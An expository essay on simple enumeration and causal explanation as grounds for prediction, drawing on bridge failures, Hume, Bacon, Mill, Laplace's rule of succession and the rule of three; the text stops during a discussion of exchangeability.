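# Simple enumeration and causal explanation as grounds for extrapolation

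## Counting cases and knowing causes: two grounds for prediction

People predict what they have not observed mainly on two grounds: the same thing has happened every time so far, or they know what makes it happen. Philosophers call the first kind of reasoning induction by simple enumeration, or just *simple enumeration*. Someone who reasons this way concludes that the next A will be B, or that all As are, because every observed A has been B, without further evidence about why. Francis Bacon dismissed it as childish four centuries ago, but everybody, including scientists, still uses it. The second kind requires a *causal explanation*, an account of what produces a regularity, which people can also use to work out what would change it.

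Simple enumeration and causal explanation usually lead to the same prediction, so nobody has to ask which one supports it. The question becomes important when the new case differs from all the old ones.

### One bridge, three lorries

Suppose a steel road bridge has safely carried 10,000 lorries, none heavier than 20 tonnes and none in severe frost. A toll-keeper has counted them and knows nothing else about the bridge. An engineer has never seen the count, but she has calculated from the drawings and the strength of the steel that the main girders will start to bend permanently under a lorry of about 30 tonnes. Someone asks them both whether each of three more lorries will get across: one of 20 tonnes on an ordinary day, one of 40 tonnes, and one of 20 tonnes on a night of severe frost.

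They agree that the first lorry will cross. The toll-keeper's argument is a more cautious variant of "Some As are B; therefore, all As are B", in which the conclusion covers only the next A. *A Survey of Inductive Generalization* (Norton, 2002) records both forms.

Engineers sometimes run a proof load test, driving a known heavy load onto a bridge to see whether it holds. *Reliability of Service‐Proven Structures*, a paper from 1988, treats years of successful service as having a similar effect on the estimate of a structure's safety. Stewart and Val explain in *Role of load history in reliability-based decision analysis of aging bridges* that a bridge that has survived its service so far has a resistance higher than any load it has yet carried. So the toll-keeper may infer that this bridge could bear 20 tonnes when the heaviest lorry crossed. That crossing alone would have established the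 same bound. The rest of the 10,000 crossings add some assurance that the result does not depend on wind, speed or the position of the wheels.

The toll-keeper can be wrong even about the ordinary lorry, because the traffic that tests the bridge may also wear it out. Earlier studies that used past vehicles as proof loads assumed that a bridge deteriorates independently of its traffic. *Resistance Assessment of Service-Proven Aging Bridges Incorporating Deterioration-Load Dependency* sets out to replace that assumption. If each lorry lengthens a crack a little, every safe crossing adds to the count of successes but also brings the bridge closer to failure.

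A record of successes can look strongest just before a failure. The King Street Bridge in Melbourne opened in April 1961, and in July 1962 one span gave way under a 47-ton semi-trailer, according to MMHN's *Northbank Heritage Trail*, a local history guide. Press' *OVERBRIDGE DROPS 18in* (1962), a newspaper report from the time, says witnesses told police that heavy vehicles had been crossing almost continuously that morning and that a 38-ton steam crane on a low loader had crossed seconds before the crash. The cracks responsible were already in the girders, and *Fracture Analysis of King's Bridge, Melbourne* (1971) later used photographs of them to reconstruct the failure.

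The engineer says no to the 40-tonne lorry because her figure is 30 tonnes. The toll-keeper has no good answer, but the form of his argument allows a bad one. If he describes his record as "every lorry has crossed safely", he may wave the new one on. If he describes it as "every lorry of up to 20 tonnes has crossed safely", he has nothing to go on. Both descriptions are true of the same 10,000 crossings, and he would have the same record whether the bridge gave way at 25 tonnes or could hold 60. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Problem of Induction* includes a safeguard in its statement of enumeration by requiring the evidence to be "enough and variable". The toll-keeper has plenty of evidence, but none of it comes from lorries over 20 tonnes.

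### What frost does to steel

The frosty night is a harder case, because the engineer can go wrong too. She knows what load the girders will bear before they bend. Cold makes steel stronger in that sense. The American Institute of Steel Construction (AISC) notes in its handbook on bridge steels that yield strength, the stress at which steel begins to deform permanently, rises as the temperature falls. She would conclude from her load figure alone that the bridge is, if anything, safer in January than in July. This puts her in a worse position than the toll-keeper, who merely lacks evidence about frost, because her causal knowledge gives her a reason to believe something that may be false.

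She has left out that a girder can fail by cracking before it bends. Cold makes steel less resistant to cracking. The energy that a steel bar absorbs before it breaks is high when the bar is warm and low when it is cold, with a steep drop in between. For commercially pure iron, *Impact and Fracture Toughness Properties of Structural Steels for Design Engineers* (Hahin, 2022) puts the upper level at 300 to 325 joules and the lower at about 5, with the drop at around −70 °C. Each additional 0.1% of carbon raises the temperature of the drop by about 31 °C, which can bring it into the range of an ordinary winter.

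A crack concentrates stress at its tip. Engineers express the concentration as a stress intensity,

$$K = C\,\sigma\sqrt{\pi a},$$

where σ is the stress in the member, *a* the size of the crack and *C* a factor for its shape and position. The crack runs when *K* reaches the steel's fracture toughness, $K_{Ic}$. Solving for the largest crack that the member can tolerate gives

$$a_c = \frac{1}{\pi}\left(\frac{K_{Ic}}{C\,\sigma}\right)^2,$$

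so halving the toughness cuts the tolerable crack to a quarter of its length. The frost changes neither the lorry nor the crack. It lowers $K_{Ic}$, and a flaw that was harmless in October may be fatal in January under the same 20 tonnes.

The tolerable crack can be very small. The Silver Bridge, between Ohio and West Virginia, collapsed in 1967 when one of the steel bars that held it up fractured. Hahin calculates that the bar, when stressed to half its yield strength, could tolerate a crack of only about 2 millimetres, and rust hid the cracks from inspectors.

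Philosophers call the parts and steps through which a cause produces its effect a *mechanism*. Here they are the flaw, the stress at its tip and the steel's loss of toughness. An engineer who knows this mechanism, the grade of steel and the size of the flaws can answer the question about frost. Knowing only the bending load is not enough, because that explains one way a bridge fails and frost makes it fail in another.

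Something like the frosty night seems to have happened at Trois-Rivières in Quebec, where the Duplessis Bridge opened in December 1947. *Rapport des commissaires relativement à l'enquête publique*, by the inquiry commissioners Lippé and Dansereau, reports nothing abnormal in the bridge's history until 25 February 1950, when a crack was found in one girder, followed by another in March. Repairs took about eight months, and traffic continued under restrictions. On the night of 31 January 1951 at least one main girder fractured, four spans fell into the river and four people died. A taxi driver who had crossed a minute or two earlier, and whom a toll-keeper would have counted as one more safe crossing, told the inquiry that the bridge had seemed to "dance" under him and that he had blamed his car.

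*The Duplessis Bridge Collapse* (2013), a blog post by An Engineer's Aspect, gives the temperature that night as −34 °C. Bridge Forum's *Bridge Failure Database* classes the collapse as brittle failure of bad new steel and gives the cause as "limited knowledge". The commissioners did not reach this conclusion. They thought the cause might lie in the bridge itself, in some phenomenon beyond the engineering science of the day, and they could not rule out sabotage. The case is not clean evidence about frost alone, since the bridge had stood through earlier winters and had already cracked. It does fit the mechanism, which requires cold, flaws and poor steel together but no unusual load.

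Knowing the mechanism of a failure also lets people act to prevent it. When the Melbourne span failed in 1962, another steel girder bridge was still under construction at Kuranda in Queensland. It had no record of crossings to extrapolate from, but investigators found brittle steel there as well. Austroads' *Responding to Fatigue Cracks in a Bridge with Brittle Steel Girders* (2025) describes how the bridge was tested extensively for flaws, repaired to remove them, and fitted with external cables to compress the bottom flange. In the formula, the repairs reduced *a* and the cables reduced σ.

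### Inside and outside the record

Four terms help describe where the two people disagree. The *target* of a prediction is the case or population of cases it is about. An *untested condition* is a circumstance present in the target but absent from every observed case, such as a weight above 20 tonnes or a severe frost. *Interpolation* is prediction about a target within the range of the observed cases. *Extrapolation* is prediction about a target that differs from the observed cases in place, time, population or conditions.

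Predicting whether the bridge will hold an ordinary 20-tonne lorry is interpolation, while predicting whether it will hold a 40-tonne lorry is extrapolation. The lorry crossing in frost is within the recorded range of weights but outside the range of temperatures. Had the toll-keeper recorded only weights, he would have mistaken this case for interpolation and could not have discovered the error from his ledger. To notice that frost is an untested condition worth worrying about, he would already need some idea of what makes bridges fall.

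Tomorrow's lorry comes later than all of the 10,000, so even the easiest of the three predictions is an extrapolation under a strict reading of the definition. In practice people ignore a difference in time unless they suspect that something has changed in the interval, for instance through rust. The question of what justifies this is old and very hard.

### Hume's problem of induction

In *Sceptical Doubts concerning the Operations of the Understanding*, the eighteenth-century Scottish philosopher David Hume uses bread as an example of inference from past cases. The bread I ate before nourished me, and this loaf looks the same, so I expect it to nourish me too. The conclusion goes beyond the premises, and Hume asks what leads the mind from one to the other. It would have to be some principle that unobserved cases resemble observed ones. Henderson, in *The Problem of Induction*, calls this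 the Uniformity Principle and sets out Hume's case against it as a dilemma.

An argument for the principle that the future will resemble the past must be either demonstrative or probable. A demonstrative argument would have to show that denying the principle is a contradiction. But there is no contradiction in supposing that the course of nature changes, that trees flourish in December and decay in June, or that the next loaf is poison. A probable argument infers from experience that because the future has so far resembled the past, it will continue to do so. This is circular, because the inference relies on the principle it is meant to support. A record of successful predictions, however long, therefore cannot prove the principle.

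Philosophers dispute how much follows from this. Henderson separates the finding that no chain of reasoning supports the inference from the further claim that the inference is therefore unjustified. Some philosophers reject the further claim, and some scholars think Hume never made it. Hume did not advise people to stop relying on the inference. He wrote that as an agent he was "quite satisfied in the point", but that as a philosopher he wanted to know its foundation.

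Hume's argument applies to the engineer as well as the toll-keeper. Even if we grant that bread nourishes through "secret powers," he argues, experience has shown only that particular loaves had those powers at particular times, and the powers might change while the bread looks the same. The same is true of steel. Engineers know how its toughness varies with temperature because laboratories strike small notched bars with a hammer at a range of temperatures and measure the energy needed to break them. An engineer who uses those results to predict how steel will behave in tomorrow's frost assumes that it will go on behaving as the bars did. Some philosophers conclude that causal knowledge is itself an indirect form of enumeration.

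Hume's argument counts equally against every prediction, so it cannot help people choose between predictions, as they must. The useful question is which predictions each ground supports, and how strongly, if we assume that nature is uniform in some respects. Hume left room for this kind of question. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he gave eight rules for judging causes and effects in his earlier *Treatise*, and allowed that a single experiment can establish a cause if the experimenter has carefully removed every irrelevant circumstance.

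We can compare two predictions by asking what uniformity each assumes. A toll-keeper who sends a lorry over in the frost assumes that this bridge responds to lorries in frost as it does in mild weather, and none of his 10,000 cases provides evidence about that. The engineer who knows about toughness assumes that the steel in the girders behaves at −30 °C as other steel of its kind has behaved at that temperature. No lorry has crossed the bridge in such cold, but laboratories have broken many steel bars in it. Her assumption could still be false, most obviously if the girders differ from the bars. The 1971 analysis of the Melbourne failure had this problem, because it had to use toughness figures from another steel that it treated as comparable.

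Still, bare enumeration is not weak in general. Norton lists facts that people knew by enumeration long before anyone could explain them, such as that salting preserves food, that green plants need light, and that diamond is the hardest mineral. Physicists still have no deeper reason to accept the value of the electron's charge than that every reliable measurement gives it. Norton's complaint is that a single instance is sometimes enough to establish a generalization, while a great many sometimes give it only slight support. Since two such inferences can have the same form but differ enormously in strength, something other than their form must explain the difference.

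## Induction by simple enumeration in Bacon and Mill

The English lawyer and statesman Francis Bacon called simple enumeration childish, although he is closely associated with induction. In his *Novum Organum* of 1620, he proposed a different kind of induction to replace it. Two centuries later, the English philosopher John Stuart Mill agreed with Bacon's criticism, but he also saw that counting cases sometimes works extremely well. He tried to say when it works and how far its conclusions can be extended beyond the counted cases.

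### Bacon's charges

In aphorism 105 of the first book of *Novum Organum* (1902 English edition), Bacon calls induction by simple enumeration "puerile" and complains that it "leads to uncertain conclusions". He argues that a single contradictory instance can overturn such a conclusion, and that people who use this method generally decide from too few facts, and "only the most obvious" ones.

Collecting more data would address the complaint that simple enumeration relies on too few facts. For example, a toll-keeper who has watched ten lorries cross his bridge can wait until he has watched 10,000.

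More data may not address the complaint that the facts are the obvious ones. The toll-keeper would learn more about frost from a single crossing on a frosty night than from another 10,000 in mild weather. He needs different cases, and he may have to go out of his way to get them. In an earlier aphorism of *Novum Organum*, Bacon contrasts hasty conclusions from a few familiar cases with sound ones gathered from "very various and widely dispersed facts".

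The danger from a contradictory instance is more complicated. If the conclusion is that all As are B, one exception refutes it, and only someone who has inspected every A is safe. But this is true of any universal claim, however its author reached it, including the claims Bacon hoped to establish himself. The more modest conclusion that the next A will be B survives an exception quite well. A European who has seen 10,000 white swans and one black one should still expect the next swan to be white. (How strongly to expect it is the sort of question Laplace tried to answer with his calculation about the sunrise.)

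I think the real weakness of enumeration here is that it gives no guidance about what to do after an exception turns up.

Bacon noticed that people tend to rescue the old rule with "some frivolous distinction" when they ought to correct it. But someone who doesn't know why the As were B will struggle to tell a frivolous distinction from a real one. Suppose a lorry falls through the bridge on a frosty Wednesday. The toll-keeper can amend his rule to exclude frost, or Wednesdays, or that make of lorry, and all three amendments fit his ledger equally well. An engineer who knows that cold makes steel easier to crack has a reason to exclude frost.

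Bacon wanted conclusions that reach beyond the cases they are drawn from. He complained that the axioms of his day were "just large enough" to fit the instances that had suggested them, and so led to nothing new. In aphorism 106 he proposed testing a broader axiom by checking whether it points to new particulars and whether these confirm it.

### The tables of heat

Bacon's own method works by elimination and reaches a positive conclusion only after "a sufficient number of negatives". He demonstrates it in the second book of *Novum Organum* by looking for what he calls the *form* of heat, meaning the law that governs heat in every kind of matter.

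Bacon begins with a table of presence, which lists 27 kinds of hot thing that otherwise differ as much as possible. They include sunshine, lightning, boiling liquids, sparks from flint, damp hay, quicklime sprinkled with water, the insides of animals and fresh horse dung.

Bacon next draws up a table of absence. A list of everything that lacks heat would never end, so he includes only things that closely resemble something hot. He contrasts moonlight with sunlight, and rotten wood that glows in the dark with red-hot metal. Where he lacks a fact, he suggests an experiment, such as focusing moonlight through a burning-glass onto a thermometer. He then lists cases of greater or lesser heat in a table of degrees. For instance, bellows make a fire hotter, and red-hot iron is hotter than burning alcohol.

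Bacon uses the tables to exclude candidates. He strikes out a candidate if, in even a single case, it is missing from something hot, is present in something cold, or changes in the opposite direction to heat. Light fails all three tests because boiling water is hot without shining, moonlight shines without being hot, and red-hot iron is hotter than an alcohol flame but less bright. Bacon strikes out "rarity", or thinness of matter, because gold is very dense and can still become red-hot, while air is thin and usually cold. He strikes out anything peculiar to the earth because the sun's rays are hot, and anything peculiar to the heavens because underground fires are hot too.

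After 14 such rejections, Bacon draws a first positive conclusion, which he calls the "first vintage". Flames and boiling liquids are always moving, bellows increase heat, and strong pressure puts a fire out, so he concludes that heat is a kind of motion, "an expansive motion restrained, and striving to exert itself in the smaller particles". Physicists now also explain a body's heat by the motion of its particles. Bacon further claims that this motion tends upwards, because a poker burns the hand sooner when the hand is directly above the fire. Physicists would not accept this claim, since hot air rising from the fire explains the faster burn.

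Bacon also turns the conclusion into a rule for producing heat. Anyone who can excite a motion of this kind in a body will heat it, whether the body is dense or rare, luminous or opaque, animal or mineral. The rule covers bodies that nobody has tried to heat, and Bacon could not have derived it from a list of hot things, however long.

### The candidate nobody thought of

Exclusion has a logical strength that enumeration lacks. If one of the candidates $C_1, \dots, C_n$ must be the cause, and observation rules out all but the last, the conclusion follows with certainty:

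$$C_1 \lor C_2 \lor \dots \lor C_n, \quad \neg C_1, \ \dots, \ \neg C_{n-1} \ \ \Rightarrow \ \ C_n.$$

Induction by elimination depends entirely on the contradictory instances that endanger enumeration, because each one permanently rules out a candidate cause. But the argument is only as good as its first premise, that the list of candidates is complete. If the true cause is missing, even a perfectly careful inquirer will either rule out every candidate or settle on the wrong one.

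One of Bacon's rejections shows how easily this can happen. He denied that a hot body warms its neighbour by passing a substance to it, since red-hot iron warms other things without losing weight. Many chemists of the late eighteenth century believed that heat was a weightless fluid, caloric. They were wrong, but his observation about iron is no evidence against them, because it rules out only a substance with weight. Bacon had not included a weightless substance in his list of possibilities.

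Bacon saw the difficulty and admits that the table of exclusions cannot be correct at first, because it rejects "simple natures" and nobody yet has good notions of what these are. He proposed motion after looking through the tables again, not by eliminating every other candidate. He calls this step "the liberty of the understanding", and a modern reader would call it a hypothesis. The commissioners inquiring into the Duplessis Bridge were in a similar position. They had candidate causes but could not be sure the list was complete, and they allowed that the cause might be something unknown to the engineering of the day.

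Mill later based his methods of experimental inquiry on elimination. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Inductive science* describes the assumption about possible causes in this kind of reasoning as revisable, which seems right. An engineer investigating a collapse has a better list of possible causes than a toll-keeper because other engineers have investigated other collapses, but she should still expect to add to it.

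Even with a complete list, Bacon could go wrong because of errors in the tables. He ruled out expansion of the whole body partly because he thought red-hot iron keeps its size, but iron expands by roughly one per cent by the time it glows red. His table of presence also includes the sting of vinegar on a wound and the burning taste of certain herbs, which have little to do with heat.

A deeper problem is that the rules assume each kind of effect has only one cause. Some bridges collapse from overloading and others from a crack. An inquirer who ruled out every factor absent from at least one collapse would rule out both causes.

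Philosophers have mostly judged Bacon's method a failure. McCaskey (2006), in *Regula Socratis*, cites Morris Cohen, who wrote in 1926 that there was no authenticated record of anyone making an important discovery by following Bacon's tables. McCaskey thinks such critics misunderstand what Bacon meant by induction, and offers the work of William Harvey and Robert Boyle as good examples of Baconian induction. Both sides could be partly right, since a scientist can learn to look for negative cases and varied conditions without drawing up a table.

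### When one case is enough

In *A System of Logic, Ratiocinative and Inductive* (1843), Mill agrees with Bacon that the mind, left to itself, reasons by enumeration. People take the cases they happen to meet and generalize if those cases all agree. Mill adds that knowing of no exceptions justifies a generalization only if we have reason to believe we would have heard of any that existed.

The most famous failure of enumeration violates this condition. Europeans believed that all swans were white, on what Mill calls genuine and unanimous experience, until they found black ones in Australia. Their earlier experience would have been the same whether or not Australia had black swans, since none of them had been there. Observing swans on European rivers for centuries more would have added almost no support for the generalization.

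Mill then asks why we should not be equally cautious about everything else. The Roman naturalist Pliny reported men whose heads grew below their shoulders. The testimony against such men was, if anything, slightly less unanimous than the testimony against black swans, which turned out to exist. Yet most people would say that Pliny's men do not exist, and Mill thinks they would be right.

Mill next considers a chemist who announces the properties of a new substance. We expect every other sample to have them, even if she has examined only one, and we would ask her to repeat the experiment only if we doubted that she had done it properly. But however many black crows people had seen, we would still believe one reliable witness who reported catching a grey crow in some unexplored region. Mill writes that anyone who could explain why a single instance is sometimes enough, while countless instances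 in other cases prove so little, would have "solved the problem of induction".

Mill gives a partial answer in the following chapter. Black swans were easier to believe in than headless men because we know from experience of other animals that colour varies more than basic anatomy. We therefore make "experience its own test", as Mill puts it, by judging a narrow generalization about swans against a wider one about which sorts of property tend to be constant.

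In a modern example from Norton, chemists measure the melting point of a few samples of bismuth and confidently state it for all bismuth. The same inference about wax is fragile because the materials differ. Bismuth is an element, while "wax" is a generic name for a family of substances.

"Swan" is more like "wax" than like "bismuth" because it covers more than one species. The Australian black swan is a separate species, so a European who had said only that swans of the local species were white would have had little to retract. The example also shows a gap in Mill's answer. We could classify the whiteness of swans with the colours of animals in general, which vary a great deal, or with the colours of adult birds within one species, which often vary much less. The result of Mill's test depends on which class we choose, and counting swans doesn't help us choose.

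Norton complains that philosophers have disparaged enumeration unfairly. They often cite its failures, most famously the inference that all swans are white, as if no sensible person would reason this way. But any inference that goes beyond the evidence can fail, and even Newton inferred that all pairs of masses attract one another because every pair he could check did.

Norton's defence seems right as far as it goes, and one of his own examples of failure suggests the cause. Until the 1950s physicists believed that the fundamental laws treat left and right alike, because every law they had found did so. In 1956 Tsung-Dao Lee and Chen-Ning Yang pointed out that nobody had checked this for the weak force, which governs some kinds of radioactive decay. Chien-Shiung Wu and her colleagues then tested it on radioactive cobalt and found that the symmetry fails. The physicists had plenty of carefully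 gathered evidence, but all of it came from other forces. Bacon's complaint about facts that lie close to hand therefore applies to experts as well as toll-keepers.

### Tomorrow's sunrise

In a later chapter, *Of The Extension Of Derivative Laws To Adjacent Cases*, Mill asks how far a regularity holds beyond our experience. Many regularities are *derivative*, meaning that they result from more basic laws together with a particular arrangement of causes, or *collocation*. Night follows day because the earth rotates in the light of a single sun. If the earth stopped turning, or a second sun appeared, night would no longer follow day, even though the laws of light and motion would be unchanged. So a derivative law is reliable only where the causes are arranged in the required way, and in general we know their arrangement only for the times and places we have observed.

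This seems to rule out predicting that the sun will rise tomorrow, which nobody doubts, because tomorrow lies outside the times we have observed. Mill answers that the sun rises because it gives out light and the earth turns, and that both will continue until something destroys or counteracts them. The sun can therefore fail to rise tomorrow only if some cause intervenes. Mill takes the record of observation to be 5,000 years long, and no such cause has had any noticeable effect in that time.

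An intervening cause would also need causes of its own, which must have existed throughout the 5,000 years. Mill considers a slow process that has been building up unnoticed, but he says that no cause we know of stays imperceptible for 5,000 years and then becomes overwhelming in a day. He also considers a body arriving from some distant region, and several separate causes coming together for the first time. Since those causes have not come together in 5,000 years, the combination must be rare. He concludes that tomorrow's sunrise is as good as certain.

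The same reasoning fails for a day 20,000 years from now. A process too slow to notice over 5,000 years could well matter over 20,000, a wandering body would have time to reach us, and a rare combination of causes would have more chances to occur. The expectation weakens steadily as we look further ahead. Mill therefore allows us to extend derivative laws only to what he calls *adjacent* cases.

The weakest step in Mill's argument is his claim about slow processes. A crack in a bridge girder is a counterexample, since it grows gradually but makes the girder collapse suddenly. Mill could reply that the collapse requires a combination of a crack, a load and perhaps a cold night, and that anyone who inspects the steel can detect the growing crack. But a toll-keeper who watches only whether lorries get across would notice nothing until the girder failed. Mill's argument holds for the sunrise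 only if neither the sun nor the earth is near a point where gradual change would have a similarly sudden effect.

### What makes a case adjacent

Mill next supposes that we knew nothing of the causes and had only the record of sunrises. We could still predict tomorrow's, he says, because 5,000 years of unbroken sunrises show that the causes have lasted that long. But we could not predict as far ahead as we could if we knew the causes, because we would not know whether they had been weakening without yet affecting the result, or whether something already in existence was about to destroy them.

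He illustrates this with a bedridden man who lives within earshot of Niagara Falls and has never seen them. The man might suppose that the sound will last for ever. If he knew that it came from water pouring over a ledge of rock and wearing the rock away, he could estimate when it would stop. Knowledge of causes can also extend a prediction. Astronomers who know how the sun produces its energy expect it to go on shining for several billion years, far longer than the 20,000 years that worried Mill.

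Mill argues that a cause that has lasted a long time will probably last a little longer, but that its presence in one place is no evidence that it is present in another. He therefore allows us to extend an unexplained regularity to a new place only if the same individual cause, not just a similar one, is probably at work there. If astronomers found a new planet in the solar system, Mill says, they could infer that it spins on its axis, because all the known planets do and the whole system probably had a single origin.

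Even when the observed cases share a common origin, their pattern may not hold for new ones. The first moons astronomers discovered all circled their planets in the same general direction, but the moons of Uranus, found later, did not. Many astronomers now suspect that an early collision knocked Uranus onto its side. Mill allowed for such "counteracting causes", but someone with only the list of moons could not have known where to expect one.

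The sun doesn't rise for part of the winter north of the Arctic Circle, even though the sun and the earth are the same bodies there as everywhere else. Someone who had counted sunrises in London and applied the rule to northern Norway would be wrong in December, but could have worked out the exception in advance by knowing that the earth's axis is tilted. So the same causes must be at work, and they must also be arranged in the same way in the respects that matter to the effect.

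There are two ways to understand "adjacent", and Mill seems to rely on both. Someone who doesn't know the causes can compare how far they are extrapolating with the length of the record. Tomorrow adds one day to a record of about 1.8 million days, while 20,000 years is four times the length of that record. This rule is sensible if whatever could break the regularity is equally likely to appear at any time, because a long record has then given it many chances to appear. The rule works badly when the risk increases over time, as it does for a bridge with a growing crack.

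The other way is to ask whether the causes at work in the observed cases, and their arrangement, are probably the same in the new one. This is the better test because it explains why the short step is usually safe and why it sometimes isn't. But people can apply it only if they know something about the causes, at least which changes are likely to make a difference. The toll-keeper can use the length of his record to support a prediction about an ordinary lorry tomorrow. The record is weaker support for a prediction about a lorry tonight, in the first severe frost, even though tonight is sooner, because the frost may change the causes at work.

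Mill thought that everyday life almost never requires us to extrapolate beyond adjacent cases. This was too optimistic, even for sunrises and bridges, because he considered only adjacency in time and place. People also often have to predict what will happen under a heavier load, a larger dose or a lower temperature.

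## How much a count of past cases can support

Mill thought that a long record supports predictions about the near future better than predictions about the distant future, but he gave no formula for the difference. The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace had already worked one out. It suits someone who has counted cases and knows nothing else about them, like the toll-keeper with his 10,000 safe crossings.

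### Laplace's rule of succession

In *A Philosophical Essay on Probabilities* (1902 English edition), Laplace begins with a small example. An urn holds two balls, each of them white or black. Someone draws a ball, puts it back, draws again, and gets white both times, so at least one ball is white. If both are white, two white draws were certain. If only one is, they had a probability of 1/4. Laplace treats these two possibilities as equally likely beforehand, so after the draws their probabilities are 4/5 and 1/5. The chance that a third draw will be white is then

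$$\tfrac{4}{5}\times 1 + \tfrac{1}{5}\times\tfrac{1}{2} = \tfrac{9}{10}.$$

He next lets the chance of success, θ, be any number from 0 to 1, and again treats every value as equally likely before seeing the evidence. Statisticians call such starting probabilities a *prior*, and this one is the uniform prior.

The result needs no calculus. Imagine dropping a point at random on a line that runs from 0 to 1, and let its position be θ. Each trial is another point that falls at random on the same line, and it counts as a success if it lands to the left of θ. A run of *n* successes then means that θ is the furthest right of *n* + 1 points. Any of the points is equally likely to be furthest right, so such a run has probability 1/(*n* + 1). By the same reasoning, a run of *n* + 1 successes has probability 1/(*n* + 2). Dividing the second figure by the first gives the probability of one more success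 after *n* in a row:

$$P(\text{next succeeds} \mid n \text{ successes}) = \frac{n+1}{n+2}.$$

This is the *rule of succession*. If only *s* of the *n* cases were successes, the probability is (*s* + 1)/(*n* + 2). For the toll-keeper's next lorry, the rule gives a probability of 10,001/10,002 that it crosses safely, which leaves about one chance in 10,000 of a collapse.

Laplace applied the rule to the sunrise. He put the start of recorded history 5,000 years back, counted 1,826,213 days, and concluded that one could bet 1,826,214 to 1 that the sun would rise tomorrow. His figures are right, since 5,000 calendar years averaging 365.2425 days contain 1,826,212.5 days, and the rule gives those odds after 1,826,213 successes.

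Laplace's formula gives the odds for someone who knows only the count of past cases. He added that the number is "incomparably greater" for someone who understands what regulates the days and seasons and sees that nothing at present can stop it.

Even for that person, the answer depends on the prior. *Induction and the rule of succession through a possibilistic inferential model lens* (Martin, Prim and colleagues, 2026) compares Laplace's formula with (*n* + ½)/(*n* + 1), which follows from a prior recommended by the English statistician Harold Jeffreys. After 10,000 safe crossings, Jeffreys's version puts the chance of a collapse at about 1 in 20,000, half of Laplace's figure. The factor of two remains however long the record grows, though it is seldom the toll-keeper's biggest worry. Both priors are supposed to express ignorance, so Martin and colleagues ask why they should disagree. Their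 own method uses no prior and generally gives a figure between the two.

### Sunrises without end

The points on the line also show what happens when someone predicts more than one case. For the next *m* trials all to succeed as well, θ must be the furthest right of *n* + *m* + 1 points, so

$$P(\text{next } m \text{ all succeed} \mid n \text{ successes}) = \frac{n+1}{n+m+1}.$$

When *m* equals *n* + 1, this probability is exactly one half. So 5,000 years of sunrises give only about an even chance that the sun will rise every day for another 5,000 years. For the 20,000 years that worried Mill, the probability is about one in five, and for a billion years it is about 5 in a million. Astronomers are much more confident than that because they know why the sun shines.

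As *m* grows without limit, the probability goes to zero. If there are infinitely many As, the law that all As are B therefore has probability zero after any number of favourable cases. Costa (2025), in *From Hume to Jaynes*, calls this probability dilution. The law corresponds to the single value θ = 1. The uniform prior spreads belief over infinitely many values and gives each one probability zero, which no evidence can raise.

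Jeffreys answered in 1939 by changing the prior. He put half of the initial probability on the law, θ = 1, and spread the other half evenly over the possible values of θ. If the law is true, *n* successes in *n* cases are certain. Under the evenly spread alternative, their probability is 1/(*n* + 1), so observing them multiplies the odds in favour of the law by *n* + 1. Starting from even odds, the probability of the law becomes (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2), which is the probability Laplace gave to a success in the next case alone.

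Costa objects that nothing in the data justifies the choice of one half. This seems right, and the choice greatly affects the result. Someone who initially gave the law a probability of one in a million would give it about one in a hundred after 10,000 favourable cases. Even that would be too high for the bridge, since nobody thinks a bridge can carry lorries for ever.

The philosopher Rudolf Carnap met the same difficulty in the inductive logic he developed in the 1940s and 1950s, where universal laws about an infinite world also had probability zero. He replied that people can do without such laws. An engineer who relies on a law of physics needs it to hold only for her bridge. Some of his successors still wanted laws to have a positive probability, and in the 1960s Jaakko Hintikka built a system that gives some initial probability to each statement about which kinds of thing exist. As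 the sample grows, the probability that there are no kinds except those already observed approaches one. But, as with Jeffreys, someone has to decide in advance how much initial probability to give such statements.

Carnap's reply is enough for most practical predictions, because they concern a limited number of cases, but it makes knowing which cases those are more important.

### What a clean record still allows

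The rule of succession gives a best estimate, but doctors and engineers often want to know how large a risk could be when nothing has gone wrong yet. For surgeons, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommend the *rule of three*. If a disaster has not happened in *n* patients, the upper limit of the 95% confidence interval for its probability is about 3/*n*, provided *n* is more than 30. After 50 operations without a disaster, a surgeon can therefore rule out only risks above about 6% at this level of confidence.

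To see where the three comes from, suppose that each trial carries the same risk *p*, and that the trials are independent, meaning that the outcome of one does not affect the others. The chance of *n* trials without a failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The upper limit is the value of *p* at which this chance falls to 5%:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad n\ln(1-p) = \ln 0.05 \approx -3.$$

When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so *p* ≈ 3/*n*.

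For the toll-keeper, the limit of 3/10,000 is 300 collapses per million crossings. A bridge that dangerous would have one chance in 20 of carrying 10,000 lorries safely, which is unlikely but not unlikely enough for him to rule out that level of risk. To bring the limit down to one in a million, he would need three million crossings without a collapse. The same arithmetic applies to using test results to forecast how often an AI system will misbehave.

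The 95% describes how often a riskier bridge would fail at least once in that many crossings, not the probability that this bridge's risk is below the limit. But under Laplace's uniform prior, the two interpretations give almost the same limit. The probability that the risk exceeds *p* after *n* safe crossings is (1 − *p*)ⁿ⁺¹, so the 95% limit is about 3/(*n* + 1).

The limit is easy to misuse as an estimate. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* (2022) warns that using upper 95% bounds to be conservative may backfire in later calculations. Suppose a machine has 50 parts, each of which has passed 300 tests without failing. The limit for each part is 1%. If an engineer enters 1% as the real risk of every part, she will calculate a 40% chance that at least one fails, even if all of them are excellent. The paper recommends being candid rather than conservative, by putting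 all the available information into the prior. The toll-keeper doesn't have this information, but he could ask the engineer for it.

### Exchangeability

All of these numbers depend on treating the unseen cases like the seen ones. Martin and colleagues point out that the usual statistical model does not allow the experiment to change from one trial to the next. Laplace makes the same point about coins. If a coin has come up heads more often than tails, we should suspect that something in the coin favours heads. But if we change the coin at every throw, it would be absurd to take the earlier throws into account when predicting the next one.

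The Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti gave the assumption an exact form in the 1930s. A sequence of cases is *exchangeable* for someone if the probability they give to any series of outcomes depends only on how many successes and failures it contains, and not on their order. For three lorries, a toll-keeper who thinks this way must give the same probability to a failure by the first, the second or the third:

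$$P(F,S,S) = P(S,F,S) = P(S,S,F).$$

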